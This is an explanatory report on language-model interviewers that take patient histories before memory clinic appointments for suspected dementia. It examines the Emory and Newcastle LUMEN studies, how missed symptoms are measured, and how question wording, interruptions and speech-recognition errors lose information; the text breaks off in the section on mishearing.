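# Safety and reliability of AI interviewers in the clinical assessment of cognitive decline

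## What an AI interviewer does before a memory clinic appointment

Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking or behaviour that leaves a person unable to manage everyday life alone. Doctors diagnose it with cognitive tests, scans and blood tests, but they start with the history, an account of what changed, when, and how quickly. An AI interviewer is a language-model program that takes a medical history by conversation before a clinician reviews the case. When dementia is suspected, it questions the patient or an informant (a relative or friend who can describe the changes), and the result goes to a memory clinic, the specialist service that investigates such cases. Most of the direct evidence comes from two teams, one at Emory University in Atlanta and one at Newcastle University in England. Both teams' programs are still research prototypes.

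### The history a clinician needs

A useful history establishes what went wrong first and whether the change came on gradually over years, happened in steps, varies from day to day or has progressed quickly over a few months. Daily function shows how far the illness has advanced. Clinicians separate basic activities, such as washing and dressing, from instrumental ones, such as handling money and medicines, which usually fail earlier. They ask about behaviour (suspicion, tactlessness, seeing things that are not there) and movement (falls, tremor, a changed walk). They also ask about sleep and mood, partly because sleep apnoea and depression can impair memory and respond to treatment. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 items that a clinician should ideally cover with every new patient,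 whatever the suspected cause. Two cognitive neurologists chose the items with treatable contributors, diseases that often occur together and commonly missed diagnoses in mind.

Patients cannot supply all of this information. Someone who forgets conversations may not know that they keep repeating a question, and people cannot observe their own behavior during sleep. An informant can provide the missing information in what clinicians call a collateral history. Relatives are often the first to notice subtle changes, according to *Automatic Analysis Of Informant-based Collateral Information For Dementia Detection*, but clinics collect their reports inconsistently because appointments are short and clinicians interpret the accounts differently.

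Daily function also distinguishes dementia from mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline beyond normal ageing that leaves the person largely independent. *Brain Health Clinic*, a page from the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, estimates that up to 20% of older adults have mild cognitive impairment. Some of them develop dementia, while others stay stable or improve.

Four diseases or groups of diseases account for most dementia, and they tend to begin differently.

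- **Alzheimer's disease**, the commonest, usually starts with gradual trouble holding on to recent events, while movement stays normal for a long time.
- **Vascular dementia** comes from a damaged blood supply to the brain. It may drop in steps after strokes or build slowly, often with slowed thinking, poor planning and an unsteady walk more than plain forgetfulness.
- **Lewy body dementia**, named after protein deposits in nerve cells, brings alertness that fluctuates, visual hallucinations, stiffness or slowness, and REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, sometimes years before anything else. Memory can hold up fairly well at first.
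- **Frontotemporal dementia** often begins before 65 with a change of personality (disinhibition, lost empathy, apathy) or with failing language.

The type of dementia affects treatment. People with Lewy body dementia, for instance, can react severely to antipsychotic drugs. The types can also overlap, since Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease commonly occur in the same brain.

A patient's history is still needed alongside blood tests for Alzheimer's proteins. A positive test indicates that the protein changes of Alzheimer's are present, but these may not be causing the patient's symptoms, because many older people have the same changes and think normally. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence in ADRD* (Breithaupt, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpreting such a test requires at least a comprehensive history, a cognitive assessment and brain imaging. It also argues that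 the history alone can distinguish many of the diseases grouped as ADRD (Alzheimer's disease and related dementias) if it establishes the earliest symptoms, the pace of decline and the level of disability. Breithaupt also leads the Emory project and so has a stake in history-taking, but the point about blood tests does not depend on that stake.

### Waits, late diagnosis and the case for an AI interviewer

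The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Survey of Memory Assessment Services in England, Wales and Jersey 2025* (2026) reports a median wait of 137 days from referral to diagnosis, up from 132 in the previous audit. Figures for individual services ranged from 12 to 1,044 days. National guidance from 2018 proposed six weeks for most patients, but only 48% of services met even an 18-week target on average. Counting from first symptoms rather than referral, people wait an average of 3.5 years for a diagnosis, according to an Alzheimer's Society finding reported by the trade magazine National Health Executive.

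Many people with dementia never reach a memory clinic. In England, 66.3% of people over 65 with dementia had a recorded diagnosis in March 2026, just short of the national ambition of 66.7%, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Kinnock, 2026, *Dementia*). By November the rate had passed two-thirds (Good News For The UK, 2026, *NHS meets dementia diagnosis target for the first time since 2020*). In Wales, it fell from 57.2% to 55.2% in a year, leaving more than 20,000 people undiagnosed (Price, 2026, *Dementia diagnosis rate falls in Wales*). For the United States, Breithaupt and colleagues cite average specialist waits of more than a year, and estimates that over half of dementia diagnoses in primary care come only at a moderate or advanced stage. A late diagnosis matters more than it used to because the new drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease work only early on.

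An AI interviewer might take the patient's history before the appointment instead of during it. American primary care visits rarely exceed 20 minutes, and even a one-hour specialist visit leaves 20 to 30 minutes for history-taking. In British memory clinics, a nurse typically leads an information-gathering appointment that lasts around two hours and is emotionally taxing for patients and carers, according to the Health Research Authority's *LUMEN Clinical Feasibility and Qualitative Assessment*. Clinics already send out questionnaires before visits, but many people never complete them, and those who do mostly tick yes or no.

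A program can spend longer with each patient than a clinician can because it has no next patient waiting. In the Emory study, its interviews lasted a median of 46 minutes, compared with 25 for the clinicians' history-taking. Patients spoke 32 to 40 words per turn to the program and 13 to the clinician. The program also raised more of the 21 core symptoms. Breithaupt and Tang add that a program that works by telephone could reach frail or rural patients and speak their preferred language, but they also note evidence that such tools perform worse for people who do not speak English.

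Another argument for using an AI interviewer is that the clinician can check any symptom it records by asking about it again. Much earlier research instead trained software to detect patterns in speech or scans that no human can perceive, so a clinician has no way to verify them.

Neither team has yet shown that its AI interviewer leads to shorter waits or more accurate diagnoses. The time saved is also uncertain, because someone has to read the record of a 46-minute conversation. A short summary would solve that problem, but it would add another piece of software between patient and doctor.

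### The two projects

The Emory agent interviews the patient and informant together, by voice, through a laptop in a clinic room. The team first tried it on five people, who gave mostly yes/no answers. They then rewrote the questions and studied 30 more people, 18 of whom brought an informant. *Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a single-site, English-only pilot that tested whether the interview is feasible but did not establish whether it is clinically useful. The team plans larger studies at several sites and a telephone version that will interview the informant separately.

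LUMEN, from Newcastle, and MemoryChat, a related program by three of the same researchers, question only the informant. *MemoryChat* (Robertson, Liang and Harrison, 2025) describes a program designed to talk with an informant and turn the conversation into a clinical summary and a preliminary diagnosis. *LUMEN* (Tang, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an early LUMEN prototype on 16 dialogues in which clinicians played the carer. *Automating collateral histories in dementia* (Harrison, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) covers the current version. The researchers consulted about 232 patients, members of the public and professionals on its questions and layout, then tested it on 54 synthetic dialogues, half role-played by clinicians and half written by the language model GPT-4. LUMEN's published accuracy figures therefore come entirely from invented patients. A first study with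 real carers is recruiting, but they will use LUMEN after a routine appointment, not before one.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose the Emory agent reaches the topic of memory and asks, "Have you noticed any recent problems with your memory?" The patient thinks for a while and says that she keeps losing her glasses.

Most voice assistants reply as fast as they can, but people with cognitive impairment often pause mid-answer to try to recall something. The Emory program therefore waits through up to 5 seconds of silence before speaking, and up to 10 after questions that call for a longer description.

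Next, a speech recognition program called Whisper converts the sound into text. The language model receives only that text, so it has no record of a patient's hesitation or glance at her husband. If Whisper transcribes "glasses" as "classes", the model receives the wrong word.

The language model in the study was Claude 3.5, several generations old by late 2026. Along with the conversation so far, it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the patient does not see. One part tells the model to act as an empathetic neurologist, let the patient take her time, and steer her back once if she wanders off the subject. The other part is an interview script covering about thirty topics, each with a main question and three or four follow-ups. Losing her glasses counts as a yes, so the model should ask for an example. It should then ask about misplaced items, reliance on notes,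 forgotten conversations, repeated questions, how long this has gone on, and whether any tasks have become harder. If she had answered no, the model should have checked once more, naming the same examples aloud, before moving to the next topic.

These branches are written in English in the prompt. No separate software makes the model take the right one, so coverage depends on how well the model follows instructions. The Emory team tried two arrangements, with 15 patients each. In the first, the model received all thirty scripts at once. In the second, it received one script at a time and had to produce the phrase "move on to next topic" to get the next.

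A speech synthesis program, Kokoro, then reads the model's reply aloud, and the cycle repeats about fifty or sixty times in a typical interview. The system stores the audio and a timestamped transcript. In the Emory design, the transcript is the end product and is meant for a clinician to read before the visit. During the study, however, the treating clinicians did not see it, so that they would take their own history as usual.

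LUMEN also uses an openly available model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to turn the transcript into a structured summary for the clinician. The time saving would come from this summary, but summarizing can also lose meaning. A carer might say that her mother loses her glasses but always has. A summary that reads "misplaces items: yes" would be accurate, but it would leave out the one detail that bears on whether anything has changed.

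### Neighbouring kinds of system

Several other kinds of software listen to people with suspected dementia, and evidence about one kind does not carry over to the rest.

A speech-based screening test uses the wording or sound of a person's speech, often a description of a picture, to estimate whether they are impaired. PuntoTest is one example. ISRCTN's *Can a speech-based tool improve early detection of memory problems*, a trial registration, describes a British study that will compare it with a standard pen-and-paper examination. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that include a test on 52 people, in which a version of GPT-4 used transcripts to identify 77% of people with mild cognitive impairment and correctly classified 83% of those without it. Such a test gives only a category, with no account of how the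 illness began. Anyone who screens positive still needs a full assessment, so a good screening test can lengthen the queue at the memory clinic.

The system in *DiAbot* chats with the user and then passes the information it gathers to a decision tree, which returns a dementia screening category. This report does not count it as an AI interviewer, because conversation alone is not enough to qualify.

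Hospitals are widely adopting ambient scribes, which record a consultation between humans and draft the note but do not ask questions. If the doctor never finds out whether the illness started with memory loss or with violent dreams, the note will not contain that information. Breithaupt and colleagues say that nobody finds this out in most office practices.

A diagnostic system names the disease. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, found that diagnostic models were 94 to 97% accurate on data like those used to build them. On outside data, accuracy in a three-way classification fell by about 7 percentage points. MemoryChat acts as a diagnostic system when it gives a preliminary diagnosis. LUMEN is a borderline case because it produces a summary, but its evaluation used fixed rules to assign each summary a diagnostic category.

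The Emory team's agent gives the clinician a bare transcript, with no diagnosis, score or recommendation. In a 2026 presentation, the team argues that a model error will therefore appear as a missed or inappropriate question and never as an invented clinical conclusion. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because a clinician can still reach a wrong conclusion from an incomplete history. The team also lists clinician-facing summaries among its next steps, and those could contain false statements about the patient.

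### How researchers score an interview

To score an interview, researchers count how often its record agrees with a reference standard, the judgement they treat as correct. Sensitivity is the share of truly present symptoms that the record lists as present, and specificity is the share of truly absent symptoms that it lists as absent. The table uses invented figures for 200 judgements, covering twenty symptoms in each of ten patients.

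| Interview record | Reference standard: present | Reference standard: absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 40 | 3 |
| Denied (raised and answered no) | 4 | 117 |
| Ambiguous or not discussed | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity here is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and specificity is 117 out of 150, or 78%. Both depend on how researchers treat the third row, which counts symptoms that the interview left unclear (ambiguous) or never raised (not discussed). If they leave the row out, sensitivity rises to 40 out of 44, about 91%, and specificity to 117 out of 120, about 98%, for the same conversations. The Emory team calculated both measures only from symptoms labelled present or absent, and reported the ambiguous and undiscussed ones separately.

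The accuracy figures also depend on the reference standard. In *A Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias*, Breithaupt, Nelson and colleagues took the clinician's interview as correct and reported 82% sensitivity and 91% specificity for the Emory pilot. The fuller paper on the pilot reports 83.5% and 100%. In that analysis, a neurologist and a trained colleague settled disagreements by reading both transcripts, so a symptom that appeared only in the program's interview could count as a true finding instead of a false alarm. This more generous standard still cannot count a symptom as present if neither interview revealed it.

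## Missed symptoms: what counts as one and how often they occur

A missed symptom is one that the patient has but that the record given to the clinician does not show as present. A symptom can be missed even when the patient answers honestly and the program follows its script exactly.

### Six ways to miss a symptom

Take a man who shouts and kicks in his sleep, a possible sign of REM sleep behaviour disorder and so of Lewy body dementia.

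An AI interviewer may never ask about a symptom, and the patient is unlikely to mention it unprompted. *True vignettes*, a 2026 collection of cases from people with Parkinson's disease, notes that patients rarely volunteer hallucinations, delusions or compulsive behaviour, sometimes because they are unsure whether they were dreaming. In *The nondeclaration of nonmotor symptoms of Parkinson's disease to health care professionals*, Chaudhuri, Prieto-Jurcynska and colleagues (2010) gave a 30-item questionnaire to 242 people with Parkinson's. The share of symptoms not reported to clinicians ranged from 31.8% for double vision to 65.2% for delusions, and vivid dreams were among the symptoms most often left out. Human interviewers also fail to ask about symptoms. *A Quality Improvement Project (QI) on Screening for Rapid Eye Movement Sleep* (Moir, Pye-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a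 memory service in Trafford, near Manchester, added a question about acting out dreams to its assessment form, then trained the nurses and sent reminders to use it.

The program may also ask and get no answer because his wife starts talking about his snoring and the conversation moves on. He may answer unclearly ("I'm a restless sleeper, I suppose"). Or he may say no, because he is asleep when it happens and, if he lives alone, nobody has told him.

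Software can also cause a reported symptom to be missed. For example, a speech recognition program might transcribe a wife's remark that "he shouts at night" as "he's out at night", which the clinician then reads as wandering. Even when the transcript is correct, a summary may reduce the remark to "poor sleep".

Some of these failures are easier for a clinician to spot than others. If nobody raised the man's dreams, or his answer was vague, a careful reader can see that the question is still open and ask about the dreams in the clinic. A false denial or a misheard sentence is harder to spot because it looks like a complete answer. A summary could hide even the open questions, so Breithaupt and colleagues want any future summary to mark clearly which symptoms the interview left ambiguous or did not discuss.

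| How the symptom goes missing | What the clinician receives | Measured in the Emory study? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never asked about | No mention of the topic | Yes, as "not discussed" |
| Asked but unanswered | A question with no reply | Yes |
| Answered unclearly | A vague reply | Yes, as "ambiguous" |
| Denied though present | A clear "no" | Yes, through sensitivity |
| Misheard | The wrong words | No: staff reviewed the transcripts before scoring |
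| Dropped from the summary | A summary without the symptom | No: the agent wrote no summary |

### A patient who denies hallucinations and describes them

Breithaupt and colleagues raise a case that is hard to classify under any definition of a missed symptom. A patient denies having hallucinations to both the agent and the specialist, yet describes experiences that are hallucinations. A scorer who went by the patient's answers would record "denied" for both interviews, and so perfect agreement between the interviewers, while one who went by the descriptions would record "present" for both.

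Patients with Lewy body disease may fail to report hallucinations without meaning to hide them, because the experiences can be slight, especially early on. *Minor Visual Phenomena in Lewy Body Disease* (Capogna, Pollarini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 studies of these experiences. Some people feel that somebody is in the room or has just left it (a presence hallucination). Others glimpse a shadow, a person or an animal moving past at the edge of their vision (a passage hallucination). In one of the studies (D'Antonio and colleagues, 2022), 12 of 35 patients had passage hallucinations. A person who glimpses a cat that is not there may well answer no when asked about hallucinations, then mention the cat ten minutes later. The cat is worth recording because these minor phenomena appear to be highly specific to Lewy body disease and help to distinguish it from Alzheimer's.

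A symptom is missed when the patient has it but the record doesn't show it, even if the patient denied having it. If the clinician receives the full transcript, which includes the patient's mention of the cat, the symptom is not missed in the strict sense, although the clinician still has to find one sentence in a 46-minute conversation and recognise what it means. If the clinician instead receives a summary that reads "hallucinations: denied", the symptom is missed.

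Some descriptions are hard to classify, even for an expert. Someone who mistakes a coat on a hook for a man has an illusion, which is a misreading of something real. But if the person only reports seeing a man, the description should be labelled "ambiguous" until somebody asks whether there was a coat. Capogna and colleagues found that researchers use the terms for these experiences inconsistently, with several names for one experience and one name for several experiences.

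Better wording helps, but the designers of the DLB Assessment Toolkit, a set of screening questions for dementia with Lewy bodies, still recommend that a clinician judge the answers. The toolkit asks carers whether the person seems to see things that are not present, and asks patients whether they have seen things that other people could not. *Cross-sectional analysis of variation in diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* used the toolkit in three English regions, where no such judgement was available. It instead counted a yes to either of the carer's questions, or to the second of the patient's two, as hallucinations. *Minor hallucinations as an early marker to differentiate dementia with Lewy bodies* combined validated questionnaires with structured interviews to look for hallucinations. Neither study relied solely on one yes-or-no question to the patient, and a test of an AI interviewer should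 not do so either.

### How the Emory team compared the two interviews

The only measured rates of missed symptoms in an AI-led dementia interview come from the Emory pilot. Harrison and colleagues' abstract on LUMEN reports no such rate.

The 30 Emory participants were 47 to 89 years old and had an average of 15.6 years of education. All could hear and speak well enough for a spoken interview, and everyone who could not live fully independently brought an informant. Each participant spoke to the agent first, in a private room with a researcher watching. A dementia specialist then interviewed them, on the same day or up to three months later. The specialists had no list of questions and did not know what the agent had asked or what the participant had told it.

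This produced 25 usable pairs of transcripts. According to an earlier version of the paper, which had 24 pairs, the others were lost because five patients moved their clinic appointments without the team's knowledge, so nobody recorded the visits, and because one specialist had seen the answers given to the agent.

A cognitive neurologist and a trained annotator then labelled every symptom in every transcript. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether a patient had reported a symptom. They resolved these disagreements by discussion, and their joint reading of both transcripts became the reference standard.

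| Label | Agent interviews | Specialist interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 208 | 171 |
| Absent (raised and denied) | 371 | 134 |
| Ambiguous | 83 | 73 |
| Asked but unanswered | 10 | 1 |
| Past history (resolved or treated) | 11 | 18 |
| Not discussed | 192 | 478 |
| Total | 875 | 875 |

The paper's text gives the number of symptoms as 32, which is probably out of date. The 875 labels for 25 patients work out to 35 per patient, as do the 840 labels for 24 patients in the earlier version's table. The slides that Breithaupt and colleagues presented in 2026 also list 35 symptoms.

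Patients saw the agent first, as they would in a clinic, but this order puts the agent at a disadvantage. By the time they met the specialist, patients had already spent most of an hour thinking about their symptoms, and some may have asked relatives about family history. A symptom that appeared during a three-month gap between the two interviews would also count against the agent. On the other hand, the patients were well-educated volunteers in a quiet room, and a telephone interview at home is likely to be harder.

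### Accuracy where both interviews gave a clear answer

The agent's sensitivity was 83.5% (95% confidence interval 76.3% to 88.7%) and its specificity was 100% (95.8% to 100%). Sensitivity was somewhat higher when the agent received one topic script at a time (87.6%) than when it received them all at once (78.7%), though the confidence intervals for these two figures overlap.

Both calculations leave out unclear and undiscussed symptoms, so every miss in this sensitivity figure is a symptom that was denied but turned out to be present. When a patient had a symptom and the agent got a clear answer about it, the agent recorded a "no" about one time in six.

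The figure also rests on fewer observations than the table suggests. Judging by the width of the intervals, roughly 135 judgements went into the sensitivity figure and fewer than 90 into the specificity figure, together about a quarter of the 875. The judgements come from only 25 people, so if the interval treats each judgement as independent, as the standard formula does, it understates the true uncertainty.

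The slides by Breithaupt and colleagues define 100% specificity as zero false positives after adjudication, which means only that the adjudicators never ruled that a symptom reported to the agent was absent. In the earlier version of the paper, which used the specialist's interview alone as the standard, specificity was 90.8%. That percentage and its interval are consistent with 89 symptoms out of 98, which leaves nine that patients reported to the agent but denied to the specialist. The adjudicators could draw on both transcripts, and they counted no conflict of this kind as a false positive.

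The adjudicators may have been right every time, since a person can easily tell a laptop about a symptom and then forget to mention it to a doctor. But the agent was scored against a standard based partly on its own transcript, which makes some errors very hard to detect. For example, a patient might misunderstand a question about tremor and say yes. If the adjudicators tend to believe a reported symptom over a later denial, they would count that mistake as a correct finding.

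Accuracy for individual symptoms is much less certain. Eighteen symptoms had at least five clear cases, and sensitivity for these ranged from 40% to 100%. Most of the confidence intervals were more than 40 percentage points wide. If the agent found two of five cases, its sensitivity would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 77%. Even finding all five would be compatible with a true sensitivity of 57%. The study therefore had too few cases to establish whether the agent is good at finding hallucinations, for example, or poor at finding falls. Even with an average of 83.5%, the agent could miss many cases of one of the symptoms that distinguish Lewy body dementia from Alzheimer's disease.

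### Symptoms outside the sensitivity figure

In the agent's transcripts, 192 symptoms were not discussed, 83 were ambiguous and 10 went unanswered. Patients had some of these symptoms, and each one they had is a miss under the definition. If one in ten of the 192 undiscussed symptoms was present, that would add about 19 misses, nearly as many as the roughly 22 false denials reflected in the 83.5% figure.

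The earlier version of the paper allows a better estimate than a guess of one in ten. It reports a sensitivity of 80.9% (interval 73.3% to 86.7%), which fits 106 symptoms out of 131. These 131 symptoms were present in the specialist's transcript and had a clear yes or no in the agent's, and for 106 of them the agent's was a yes. But the specialists' transcripts showed 164 present symptoms in total. For the other 33, the label from the agent's transcript was ambiguous, unanswered, past history or not discussed. If all 33 count as missed, the agent's record showed 106 of the 164 symptoms that the specialists found, or about 65%. Breithaupt and colleagues do not report this percentage, but it is closer than 83.5% to what a clinic would want to know, which is how much of what a specialist finds will already be in the record.

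By the same calculation, the specialists missed a larger share of symptoms. The agent's transcripts contained 204 present symptoms, and the specialists' transcripts contained 106 of these (52%). Together, the two interviews turned up 262 present symptoms, fewer than half of which appeared in both, so neither interview comes close to a complete history.

None of these figures include symptoms with no evidence in either transcript. If a man acts out his dreams but denies it to both interviewers, the agent's result is even counted as a correct negative.

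The overlap between the two records gives a rough idea of how many symptoms both interviews might have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The fewer marked fish they find, the more fish there must be that neither catch included. With 204 symptoms in one record, 164 in the other and 106 in both, the same method gives a total of about 316, so around 54 appear in neither record, or a little over two per patient. The method assumes that a symptom missed in one interview is no more likely to be missed in the other. This is doubtful, because a patient who is unaware of a symptom will deny it to any interviewer, and some informants held back in front of the patient. For these reasons 54 is probably too low, though any wrong "present" labels would have raised the estimate. Settling the matter would take evidence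 from outside both interviews, such as a separate talk with the informant, an overnight sleep study or a year of follow-up.

### Wider coverage and the specialists' reasons for asking less

To compare how fully the two interviews covered symptoms, the team counted only the 21 core symptoms and excluded two patients who had arrived with a diagnosis from another clinic, since a specialist has less reason to take a full history from them. For the median symptom, the agent did not raise it in 3 of 23 interviews (13.0%), and the specialists did not raise it in 7 of 23 (30.4%). An abstract by Breithaupt and colleagues for a neurology meeting gives lower rates for the same study, 9.1% and 22.7%, but the ratio between them is similar.

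Asking about more symptoms did not make the answers noticeably vaguer. The median ambiguity rate was 13.0% for the agent and 16.7% for the specialists, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Some of the agent's omissions occurred because 11 of the 30 interviews ended before the script was finished.

Breithaupt and colleagues warn against reading the agent's greater symptom coverage as superior performance, because the specialists may have asked exactly what they needed to, which the paper calls "appropriately less symptom coverage". A specialist forms a suspicion within minutes and pursues it. Referral notes may already list sleep apnoea, so the specialist has less reason to ask about it. A doctor who has watched a patient walk in also has less need to ask about gait, and an audio recording doesn't capture that observation.

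The label counts give this argument some support. The agent discussed 286 more symptoms than the specialists did (683 versus 397), and its transcripts contained 37 more present symptoms, about one and a half per patient, and 237 more denials. Of the symptoms the specialists raised, 43% were present, compared with 30% for the agent. Specialists evidently did not skip questions at random, since in the earlier version of the paper the agent found at most 89 present symptoms among the 460 that they had passed over, fewer than one in five.

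Some of the questions the specialists skipped were relevant. The list of 21 core symptoms favours the specialists, because the team kept only symptoms that came up in at least 40% of the specialists' interviews and that the clinic's leaders considered important. If the clinic regards depression and sleep apnoea as core symptoms, failing to ask about them was probably not always good clinical judgement. Both are also treatable, so asking about them can help the patient whatever the eventual diagnosis. Similarly, Chaudhuri and colleagues report that many patients began appropriate treatment only after the Parkinson's questionnaire revealed their symptoms. That was a paper form for a different disease, so the finding supports asking every patient a fixed set of questions more than it supports having a language model ask them.

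The extra denials are harder to value because the data do not yet justify trusting them. In the earlier version, 114 of the agent's denials concerned symptoms on which the specialist also got a clear answer, and in 25 of them (22%) the specialist's answer was yes. The error rate across all the denials may be lower, because specialists tend to ask about symptoms they already suspect. Breithaupt and colleagues hope that clinicians will one day be able to trust an "absent" label and spend their time elsewhere. A reliable "no" to hallucinations, for example, would help a clinician rule things out.

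The agent's wider coverage looks like an advantage for treatable problems, but its benefit for diagnosis is unproven. The team plans to study whether the additional symptoms help patients. A direct test would have specialists commit to a diagnosis and a treatment plan, then show them the agent's findings and count how often they change either one.

### The chance of at least one miss in a patient

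The sensitivity of 83.5% applies to individual symptoms, and each patient a clinician sees has several. The agent's transcripts contained 208 present symptoms across 25 people, or about eight each.

Suppose a patient has eight symptoms, gives a clear answer about each, and each has an 83.5% chance of being recorded as present. If misses are independent, the chance that all eight are recorded is 0.835^8, or about 24%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 76%. The average number of misses is 1.3. Across the confidence interval for sensitivity, the chance of at least one miss ranges from 62% to 89%. With the stricter sensitivity figure of 65%, which also counts unclear answers and unasked questions as misses, it rises to 97%.

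A typical record would therefore be missing at least one symptom, even though the accuracy figure sounds high. Many of these omissions would be harmless, such as a third example of poor memory from a patient who has already described forgotten appointments and repeated questions. But omitting the only mention of hallucinations could change the diagnosis.

The 76% depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, and they probably cluster in certain patients. A patient who is unaware of her decline may deny most of her symptoms, and if she came without an informant, nobody will correct her. Clustering lowers the share of patients with any miss but raises the number of misses among those who have one. If the agent finds 95% of symptoms in half of its patients and 72% in the other half, the average is still 83.5%, but 63% of patients have at least one miss. In the worse half, 93%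 do, and patients average more than two misses each. In the most extreme case, where the agent finds either all of a patient's symptoms or none, only 16.5% of patients would have a miss, but each of them would have all eight symptoms missed.

Differences between symptoms have the opposite effect. If the agent always finds four of the eight symptoms and finds each of the others only 67% of the time, average sensitivity hardly changes, but the chance of at least one miss rises to 80%. Both patterns are plausible in the Emory data, given how widely sensitivity varied from symptom to symptom. A count of misses for each of the 25 patients would show which pattern dominates, and whether a clinic should recheck a few questions with everybody or repeat the whole history with the patients whose records are least reliable.

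## How the conversation loses information

An AI interviewer can miss symptoms because the patient has forgotten them or never noticed them. It can also miss symptoms the patient could have reported, because the question is confusing, the program talks over the answer or mishears it, or the interview stops before the topic comes up. Developers have more control over these conversational problems than over a patient's memory, although most of the remedies they have suggested are still untested.

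### Question wording

The Emory agent's first script consisted mainly of yes/no questions, with an instruction to ask for an example after every "yes". The first five participants gave such short answers that Breithaupt and colleagues rewrote the script to open with a broad question and explore the reply with follow-ups, as clinicians usually do.

A yes/no question makes patients classify their own experiences. For example, a patient asked whether she has trouble with language must decide whether struggling to recall a neighbour's name counts. An open question leaves that decision to the clinician who reads her answer, but it also requires more recall, which may be the ability that is failing. The rewritten script therefore offers memory aids, such as "in the past couple of years" or "while walking or driving". The team did not score the two versions against each other, so we don't know how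 many more symptoms the rewrite captured.

Some questions in the new script still cover several things at once. For instance, after a patient denies memory problems, the agent asks about four difficulties in one sentence. A "no" then looks like a denial of all four, but a forgetful patient may have answered only the last one she heard. One participant wanted such questions broken up. Another complained that the agent used terms such as "activities of daily living" without defining them.

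Unfamiliar terms are probably a bigger obstacle for people with less schooling, but the Emory study could not test this because every participant had at least 12 years of education. The LUMEN team sought a wider range of people for its design workshops. Early findings in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Dementia Care* (Harrison, Elsharif and Taylor, 2025) suggest that people with lower digital literacy may struggle with the interface and some technical terms. Someone who does not understand a term may simply say no, which will look like an ordinary denial in the transcript.

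### Turn-taking

A voice program has to guess from silence when a person has finished speaking. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) found that people with dementia spoke more slowly than cognitively normal older adults even when reading aloud, and recommends that programs wait longer.

The Emory team chose its silence limits of 5 and 10 seconds by watching patients, without formally comparing different waits. Participants liked the result, and one appreciated that the agent "doesn't interrupt". But waiting the full 5 seconds before each of the agent's 50 to 65 turns would add four to five and a half minutes to a typical interview. A patient who needs 12 seconds to find a word will still lose her turn, and her unfinished answer will look like a short one in the text.

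Patients also interrupt the program. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 35 real follow-up calls after cataract surgery. The researchers come from Newcastle University and Ufonia, whose voice agent makes such calls in routine care. In 20 of the calls, the patient and agent talked over each other during a part that mattered for safety. Of the 27 overlaps, 22 occurred during history-taking. Only three were clear attempts to take over the conversation. In most, the patient replied to the first part of the agent's longer turn or answered as soon as the topic was clear.

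Such an overlap can remove part of a question from the transcript. Many voice agents use the same chain of three programs as the Emory agent. In the type the researchers studied, the system stops talking when the patient interrupts, and cuts its last turn in the transcript to the words it had already spoken. The language model must then determine from a partial question and the patient's reply whether to ask again.

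The test of that decision used four fast models and simulated patients (language models instructed to play a patient). Each model was supposed to ask about redness in the eye. In one set of trials, the patient said a dismissive "no" before the question was complete. In the other, the patient changed the subject to blurry vision. The table shows how often each model failed to complete the question. Each figure is based on 30 trials.

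| Model | Patient cuts in with "no" | Patient changes the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7% | 30.0% |

Without an interruption, the models almost never failed. Every model handled a change of subject better than an early "no", probably because "no" looks like an answer.

A patient who says "no" halfway through a question may have understood it, and many doctors would accept the answer. But a clinician reading the transcript cannot tell whether the patient understood. If the agent gets as far as "Have you ever seen things that" and the patient says no, she may be denying hallucinations or answering some other question that she expected to hear. The 83.3% is therefore the rate of unfinished questions, and the rate of wrong answers must be lower.

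The models also responded inconsistently to polite interruptions, so a clinic could not rely on patients' politeness to prevent these failures. When the simulated patient said "sorry to interrupt" before mentioning blurry vision, Gemini's failure rate fell from 66.7% to zero, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60.0% to 76.7%.

Models that reason at length before replying might do better, but they can take several seconds or longer to start answering, which is awkward on a telephone call. Ellis and colleagues treat about one second as the practical limit for the language model's share of the delay. The models they tested take roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and detecting the end of a turn, transcribing it and producing speech all add to that. A memory interview may allow more time. The Emory agent already waits several seconds, so a program could reason during the silence and discard its draft if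 the patient started talking again, though neither study tried this.

These failure rates come from text simulations of English-language cataract follow-up, in which every simulated patient had the same personality and no cognitive impairment. A dementia interview covers far more topics, often with a spouse present, so there are more opportunities for interruption. The Emory team scored whether the agent gave people a chance to respond, but not what happened when people spoke over it.

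### Mishearing

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number the person said. A dropped "um" counts as much as a dropped "not". *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a patient says his eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty" and the transcript reads "it's painful".

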